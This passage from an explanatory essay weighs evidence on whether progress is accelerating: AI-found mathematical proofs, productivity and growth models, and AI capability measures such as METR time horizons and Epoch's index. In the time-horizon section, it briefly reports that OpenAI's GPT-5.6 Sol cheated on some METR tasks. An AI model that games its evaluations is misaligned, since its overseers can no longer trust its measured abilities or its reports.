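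These manuscripts have had much less checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The mathematicians who advised it on the release have not endorsed the findings. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up a favourite problem and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The number of discoveries among the 722 manuscripts remains uncertain.

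The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it would explain a great deal about how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. In August Anthropic had said it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

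One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that the proof builds on.) They addressed each of the ways in which a formal proof can mislead:

- **Bugs in the checker.** Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks with several independent programs. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.
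- **Extra assumptions.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. All 175,187 modules of the code passed, and the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
- **The wrong statement.** Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit this proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version.

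A few of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the full proof with Lean's standard checker, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The checked code also covers a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. The original length is therefore a poor measure of the argument's depth.

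The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, then at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was very excited by the result but said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

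That limits what people can learn from the proof, but mathematicians can use the theorem at once. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* points out that many existing results depend on the Riemann hypothesis. A machine-checked proof should turn at least some of them into theorems even if nobody finds the argument illuminating.

These results are strong evidence that AI has sped up the solving of open problems in mathematics. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and that a few of those it solved might be high-profile. By November 2026 AI had solved hundreds, including two of the most famous. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even OpenAI's weaker October result on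 the Riemann hypothesis in his lifetime.

It is much less clear whether the pace will keep rising. Mathematicians had built up a stock of open problems over more than a century, and a new method can make progress fast while the easier ones last, then slower. Three months of results are not enough to distinguish a temporary burst from a lasting increase in the growth rate. A better sign of lasting acceleration would be AI systems posing good new problems as fast as they solve old ones, or mathematicians using the new proofs to prove results they couldn't prove before.

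### Where the check is an experiment

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof and reject thousands of bad attempts along the way. A biologist with a promising theory often has to grow cells to test it, and a drug company has to treat patients and wait for the results.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that thinking, reading and writing take up a share p of the time in a project, and that AI makes this part s times faster but does nothing for the experiments. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

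1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If thinking takes nearly all of a research project's time, as in pure mathematics, making it ten times faster makes the project nearly ten times faster. If thinking takes half the time, the same speedup makes the project only 1.8 times faster, and even instant thinking would at most double its speed.

The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the amount of experimental work stays fixed. AI could help researchers choose better experiments or replace some with predictions. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins that researchers would otherwise have to determine in the laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that researchers had determined by experiment over several decades, and many fields have no comparable data. Eroom's law is another reason for caution, since developing new drugs grew more expensive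 for decades even as the technology improved.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences, including biology, medicine, chemistry and physics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, since more productive scientists may have adopted it sooner. Most of the papers also predate the AI systems used for the mathematical proofs.

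The study measured papers and citations, so it can't show that discoveries sped up at the same rate. It found that the range of topics shrank by nearly 5% as scientists adopted AI. Hao and his colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data. If so, AI could raise the number of papers in a field while fewer people work on questions that need new experiments.

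## Living standards and economic growth

Nordmann's main evidence against acceleration was a comparison of his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s she saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes, most vaccines and all antibiotics come into use, and Nordmann wrote that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. The main new technologies he had seen in his own life were computers and the contraceptive pill.

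### Two lifetimes

He gave no source for the 80% figure, but it is roughly right and probably a little low. Infant deaths are the best-recorded part of child mortality. In Germany, about 226 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year in the early 1880s, compared with about 24 in West Germany in 1965, a fall of 89%.

But infant mortality fell by just as large a proportion in his own lifetime. Between 1956 and 2008, when he wrote the essay, the German rate fell from about 39 per 1,000 to 3.5, or 91%. The rate halved about every 25 years during his grandmother's life and about every 15 years during his. The absolute gain was larger in her lifetime, with about 200 more babies in every 1,000 surviving by the end of it, compared with 35 more in his.

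Medical inventions also explain less of the early fall than he implied. The German rate had already fallen to about 60 by 1938, before doctors had penicillin. Cleaner water, safer milk and better food probably caused much of the decline.

His claim that deaths from cancer and stroke "continue practically unabated" was wrong. In the United States, age-adjusted death rates between 1960 and 2007 fell by only about 8% for cancer but by about three-quarters for stroke.

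Nordmann compared about 80 years of his grandmother's life with 52 of his own, but a fair comparison would cover the same number of years for each. Since 2008 he has seen smartphones, cheap solar power and AI systems that write software. The result also depends on whose lives are compared. In the early 1950s more than a fifth of the world's children died before the age of five, and fewer than 4% do now, so for most of humanity the larger gain came in his lifetime.

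Finally, the comparison needs one rule for dating inventions. The telephone and the light bulb were invented before Nordmann's grandmother was born, so they belong on her list only because they spread during her life. Yet Nordmann also put the computer on her list, though hardly anyone used one before the 1960s. If the rule is wide use, as it was for TomC's list, the computer belongs to Nordmann's own lifetime.

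### Gordon's slowdown

The Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon made a much stronger case for Nordmann's impression in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed almost everything about daily life, including food, heating, housework, travel and health. Many of those changes could happen only once. Computers after 1970 mostly changed entertainment, communication and how people handle information.

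His main measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. These are his estimates for the United States.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) plotted Gordon's series by decade beside his own. Growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has "slowed to a crawl since 1970". Nordhaus estimated growth of 1.0% a year for 2000 to 2014, which was higher than Gordon's estimate, but he also saw no sign of acceleration.

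In the strict sense, then, American productivity decelerated after 1970. Gordon's figures show output per hour growing 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. At those rates, an hour of work that produced 1 unit in 1920 produced 4 in 1970 and about 8.2 in 2014, so the slower period added more in absolute terms, and in fewer years. Infant mortality shows the opposite pattern, with larger percentage improvements in the later period and larger absolute improvements in the earlier one.

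One reply to Gordon is that the statistics miss much of what computers provide, because a free search engine or map adds almost nothing to measured output. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that people fail to appreciate what is happening in Silicon Valley "because we don't have a good way to measure it".

Some of this is surely true, but the error would have to be very large to hide an acceleration. If productivity had grown by 3% a year for 20 years while the statistics showed 1.5%, they would be missing output equal to a third of what they count, or about $30,000 a year for each American. Gordon also points out that older statistics missed a lot, such as the value of running water and lower child mortality. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown had little to do with how much information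 technology a country made or used.

Nordhaus also tested the idea by looking at productivity in the industries that use computers. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, these industries would seem to produce more from the same inputs. He found no broad jump in their measured productivity up to 2014.

The other reply is that a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, takes a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity in 1990. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large gains only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central steam engine with a motor on each machine and rearranged the building to suit. A similar delay is a good explanation of why computers did little for productivity before the mid-1990s, but it is a weak defence of a forecast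 unless the forecaster says how long the delay should last. Gordon thinks the gains from computers came between 1994 and 2004 and then ended.

### Fast inside computing, slow outside

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, offered a way to reconcile Kurzweil's charts with evidence like Gordon's. He wrote that people whose lives centre on computers had seen the fastest technological advance ever, but that outside that narrow sector the pace had "slowed to a crawl". As examples, he wrote that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly, and that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather.

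A commenter named Tom T. replied that publishing contracts, not technology, had kept him from downloading the book. Amazon began selling books for its Kindle reader two years later. This fits fairly well with Quiggin's larger argument that everything depends on how much of the economy goes digital.

He thought computers might keep doing much the same jobs for almost nothing, in which case their share of spending would shrink and their progress would stop mattering to growth. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each activity would then improve at something like the pace of computing. He thought a switch to digital methods had made annual productivity growth in communications jump from 4 or 5% to 70% around 1990.

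Whether economic growth speeds up as computing improves depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage rise in the amount people buy for each 1% fall in price. As computing gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. Suppose computing improves by 40% a year and everything else by 1%. If computing makes up 5% of the economy, overall growth is about 3%. If its share rises to 20%, growth is almost 9%, and if it falls to 1%, growth is 1.4%. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a "knife-edge".

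He suggested that the elasticity might stay there because of problems like weather forecasting, where each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power, so exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in forecasts. (He called such problems "polynomial", but the second commenter pointed out that he meant exponential.) In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be slightly above one.

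Nordhaus looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The information-technology categories taken together gained share as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent pattern when he tested the six of them separately.

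Quiggin has stood by the review. In 2012, in *Singularity review repost*, he saw little need to change it, and on 19 October 2026 he republished it as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Some of it has aged. He had written that biotechnology had produced nothing remotely comparable to penicillin or the Pill, but many people would now cite the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as comparable. His economic question is still open. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (29 November 2026), he wrote that AI could grow until it took over the economy, or could transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible".

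### Twelve thousand years of growth

Gordon's figures start in the nineteenth century. Over a much longer span, the growth rate has risen. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which gave an economic foundation to the feedback in von Foerster's population formula.

Let A be the level of technology and P the population, with a fixed amount of land. Output is AP^α, where α is less than one because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Before modern times, Kremer assumed, any rise in income led to more surviving children until income per person was back at subsistence level, so better technology produced more people rather than richer ones. Population then grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of coming up with an idea, so technology grows at a rate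 gP, where g is a constant. Together these give

growth rate of population = gP/(1 − α).

Growth is hyperbolic when a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. Kremer found that human population growth roughly fit this pattern for most of history.

His second test compared groups of very different sizes that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out. This order fits the model, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate.

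In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar model to world output instead of population. He used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and allowed for random shocks. In the best fit, each doubling of world output raised its growth rate by about 46%. The model projected that output would reach infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a history of steady growth would suggest, and did not expect infinite output. He also noted that adding natural resources to the model could produce a collapse as well as an explosion.

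Roodman's date of 2047 depends heavily on ignoring the last half-century. If output followed a smooth curve with his exponent (about 0.55) and reached infinity in 2047, it would have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. With the same exponent and actual growth of 3%, the curve reaches infinity in about 2080. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued similarly, but without a calculation, that periods of fast or slow growth tend to persist and that Roodman's model leaves this out. The participant thought the present slow period should delay his date by at least 20 to 40 years.

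The ancient figures are also largely guesswork. Estimates of the world population in 10,000 BCE range from 1 million to 10 million. Nobody recorded output, so economic historians multiply the estimated population by an assumed income near subsistence, which makes the early part of Roodman's output curve mostly a population curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the data are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps in the growth rate, the pattern Hanson sees in the same history.

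The model fits worst in the period with the best data. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% a year over the following decades. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put growth in 2024 at 3.3%. Kremer's mechanism explains the slowdown fairly well, because higher incomes stopped leading to more children. Falling research productivity has slowed growth further, since each researcher now adds a smaller percentage to technology than Kremer's constant g implies. For the old acceleration to resume, something other than a growing population would have to supply the extra ideas.

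### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what signs should appear if an economic singularity is approaching, and his 2017 revision of the paper gives a full account of the tests for them. He published the final version as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

His model has two inputs. Labour grows slowly, while "information capital", such as computers and software, gets better by a fixed percentage every year. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with the other as relative costs change. Output then grows at the rate

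α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n,

where α is capital's share of income, h the yearly improvement in capital, s the share of output that people invest, Y/K the output from each unit of capital, and n the growth of the workforce.

If the elasticity is below one, α shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce, however good computers become. If it is exactly one, growth is steady. If it is above one, α rises towards 100%, output per unit of capital rises at the rate h, and growth speeds up without limit. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, because output grew so much that even workers' tiny share of it was large.

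He uses an aircraft crew to illustrate why people who can be replaced matter so much. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

Output in Nordhaus's model follows a double exponential and is finite at every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, because firms collect data as they produce and the data improve their capital. Nordhaus assumes the yearly improvement in capital without modeling its cause.

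The table compares his 2017 results with later readings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which uses American data and was updated on 1 July 2026.

| What the test asks | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution above one? | Ambiguous, close to one | Not tracked (too hard to measure) |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No | Neutral |
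| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Is capital growing ever faster than output? | No | Not tracked (direction unclear) |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Are the statistics hiding fast productivity growth? | No | Not tracked (too hard to measure) |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests for the singularity passed. An earlier draft had seven tests, of which Futurism reported that two passed. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point when economic growth exceeds 20% a year, which happens in his simulation when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. By extending the recent trend, he estimated that this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the published introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he called his conclusion that the singularity is not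 near "tentative".

The fourth test probably shouldn't count against a singularity. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains, an automated economy would get ever more output from each unit of capital, so the ratio of capital to output could fall. The first test is the most informative, but economists cannot measure the elasticity precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below one.

Of the 12 indicators on Stanford's full list, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence, and six showed no evidence either way. The researchers compare each series with the range they would expect if it had stayed around its 2010 level, so a share can be rated "strong" merely because it has kept drifting upwards, as both of the strong indicators have. In an earlier edition of the tracker, the economist Phil Trammell wrote that there was still little evidence of rapid automation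 in economy-wide data.

### The American pickup since 2019

American productivity growth has improved since Gordon and Nordhaus wrote. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The headline figure of 3.6% is that quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, a measure that is volatile. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the more useful comparison between growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019 and 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

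At those rates, output per hour doubles in 32 years instead of 47. That is acceleration in the strict sense, but only from an unusually weak period. The new rate is close to the American average since 1947 and well below Gordon's 2.8% for 1920 to 1970. The estimate also depends on the starting date and on data revisions. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023 and finds growth of 2.7% a year from then to the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year with no change in output.

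The Tribune reports that workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47% went to capital and other income. If that share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, as Nordhaus assumed, it would reach 80% in about 2096. The record low is therefore roughly consistent with his projection and doesn't bring forward the date he projected for reaching 80%.

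It is unclear how much of the pickup comes from AI. When productivity jumped in 2025, economists pointed to AI investment that was raising output while hiring slowed, according to ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised*. But building data centres raises output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive. If the pickup is dated from 2019, it also started before most firms used the new AI systems. Europeans could buy much the same software, yet output per hour in the euro area rose by about 1% between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with almost 7% in the United States.

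Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth vary widely. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.15 percentage points a year from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.2 from economists at the IMF and 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% over ten years, with forecasters who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Even if AI had caused all of the American pickup of 0.7 points, the increase would fall within the OECD range and far below the 30% forecasts.

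However, a large economic change may have begun even if the measured gains are small. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) notes that direct estimates of AI's effect on productivity are still scarce, and uses the Industrial Revolution as a comparison. Between about 1760 and 1840, productivity growth rose from roughly 2% to 5% per decade. This raised the annual growth rate by about 0.3 percentage points, a change that would be hard to distinguish from normal revisions to modern statistics.

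## Measured progress in AI systems, 2023 to 2026

AI's economic effects may take years to appear in statistics, so much of the recent argument about acceleration concerns tests of the AI systems themselves. Researchers mostly rely on two measures. A time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and a capabilities index combines its results on many tests into one score. Both rose quickly between 2023 and 2026. Whether the rise accelerated depends on the starting date, the models included and the kind of task.

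### Time horizons

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two because models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers then write harder tests, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a common scale based on how long a task takes a skilled person.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest has 66 small steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR records which tasks each model completes and fits a curve,

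p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The constant β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may finish them in minutes.

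Measured progress depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Those two figures also imply that success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. The model would still have a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. This means a few lucky or unlucky results change the estimated horizon a lot, and METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours.

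In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and estimated the trend again from three starting dates.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A shorter doubling time is acceleration in the strict sense. But the three periods overlap and all end with the same recent models, so they are not three independent readings of a doubling time that keeps shrinking. A single switch to a faster rate around the start of 2024 could produce the same pattern. The year before was also unusually flat. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and leading models a year later did little better, which makes a trend that starts in 2024 look steep. (In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, but that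 would lengthen the latest doubling time by only a few days.)

*METR Time Horizons* considers whether the faster growth in time horizons during 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. Companies had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards success. They also let models compute for longer before answering. If the extra computing was the main cause, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues, growth may soon fall back to its old rate. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, the older rate. That would put AI about two years ahead of the old trend.

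METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the newest models. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above that length. In June it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than a year of progress at the rate since 2024. Time horizons are good evidence that progress had sped up by 2025, but the recent estimates are too uncertain to show whether it sped up again in 2026.

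### An S-curve and a curve to infinity

Some critics think even a steady exponential overstates progress. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed the curve's midpoint. They also modelled basic ability and reasoning ability as separate S-curves, so that a new training method brings rapid progress that later slows.

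Their first result could be tested against later models, because a logistic curve that has passed its midpoint can at most double again. METR's January table put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, so a curve past its midpoint there would level off below 11 hours. METR's estimates for the next two leading Anthropic models were about 12 hours and at least 16 hours. These estimates are strong evidence against a ceiling that low, but not against a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, which would still look exponential today.

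The forecast *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, had the opposite problem. Its model of AI timelines gave substantial weight to superexponential growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D.

If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its initial length. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, criticises this and much else in the forecast.

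If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a time horizon of one hour grows to a month of human work (about 167 hours) in 24 months. A horizon of one second gets there in 39 months. Starting 3,600 times lower delays the result by only 15 months, whereas the delay would be 53 months if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months. The forecast date thus depends much more on the assumed 10% reduction than on how capable AI was at the start.

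An infinite time horizon is less absurd than von Foerster's infinite population, however, because it would mean only that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, relays a common argument that growth must eventually become superexponential, because a system that can plan and correct its own errors well enough to finish tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but still thought superexponential growth plausible.

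Todd's argument is a good reason to expect faster growth at some point if AI is going to match people on long projects, but neither the start date nor the 10% figure follows from it. METR's shorter doubling time after 2024 fits the forecasters' curve and a one-time switch to a faster rate equally well.

### One score from many tests

A capabilities index avoids the need to time people. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers built an index of mathematical ability from the formula

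chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known results. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that other models link them.

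The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's general score, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

An index without a natural zero has no doubling time. When researchers say the index has accelerated, they mean it gains more points per year than before. This is acceleration in the strict sense only if each point represents roughly the same percentage gain in some underlying ability. That assumption is reasonable because the index behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon, but the formula does not guarantee it.

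The scores are also rather uncertain. In Epoch AI's table of leading models, Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024 scores 135.2, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes that interval as wide as almost 11 months of progress, so a single new model scoring above the trend line is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

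### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether capabilities had accelerated, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

- only models that beat every earlier model, each placed at its release date
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
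- the best score available on each day, so that a record that stood for six months counts for more than one that stood for a week
- the same daily series, but with a straight line from each record to the next instead of a flat stretch and a jump

The last method matters because a company can release the same progress in smaller steps, which adds points to the chart and can make progress look faster. Epoch reached the same general conclusions with all four methods.

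The researchers then compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This tests a curve better than a close fit to past data, which was all von Foerster and the compilers of milestones had. The researchers also checked whether removing any single model would change which curve predicted best.

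Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted them best. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

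This is probably the best public evidence that AI progress has accelerated, and it fits a switch to a faster rate better than a rate that keeps rising. Nagy and his colleagues found a similar pattern in computing hardware, where two joined exponentials slightly outperformed a curve that reaches infinity. But none of Epoch's eight curves levels off, so the test can't distinguish a lasting faster trend from the early part of an S-curve.

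WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and gives them no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. Epoch has no comparable evidence for work that is harder to check.

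Growth in the best score across all companies has not clearly sped up again since then. On Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 14.

### One company or the whole industry

Combining companies' figures can also show acceleration even if no single company's growth is accelerating. Todd makes this point about revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, so the growth rate of total revenue was rising towards tenfold because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue each year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their total rises 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although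 neither company's growth rate has changed. A chart of the best AI model at each date can bend upwards for the same reason when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead.

Claude Mythos Preview set off a dispute of this kind in April 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, the AECI, from a set of internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Mythos Preview's jump on the AECI and puts the new slope at between 1.86 and 4.28 times the old one. But the technologist and writer Ramez Naam converted the same scores to Epoch's scale and plotted them beside models from OpenAI and Google, and on that chart Mythos Preview was in line with the industry's trend. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the two charts used the same data for Anthropic. The company had made about six months of progress in 2.2 months, but only relative to its own trend.

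The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to Anthropic's earlier trend. One explanation is that Mythos Preview's gain came from a single large increase in model size.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam looked instead at OpenAI's tests of its models on tasks taken from the company's own research, and he read the results as flat. These tasks are closer than most benchmark questions to the work that would speed up AI development, so his reading makes it harder to infer faster research from rising benchmark scores. However, the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and scores on hard tasks can change little for a while even as the models improve at parts of those tasks.

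### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores, the computing power used for training, headcount, staff surveys and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

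The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

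The broader range is the better guide because a confidence interval doesn't account for most of the uncertainty about which data to use. Bot Mutiny reports the effect of some of these data choices.

| Data and method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, as in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, with newer unreleased ones added | 1.9 times |
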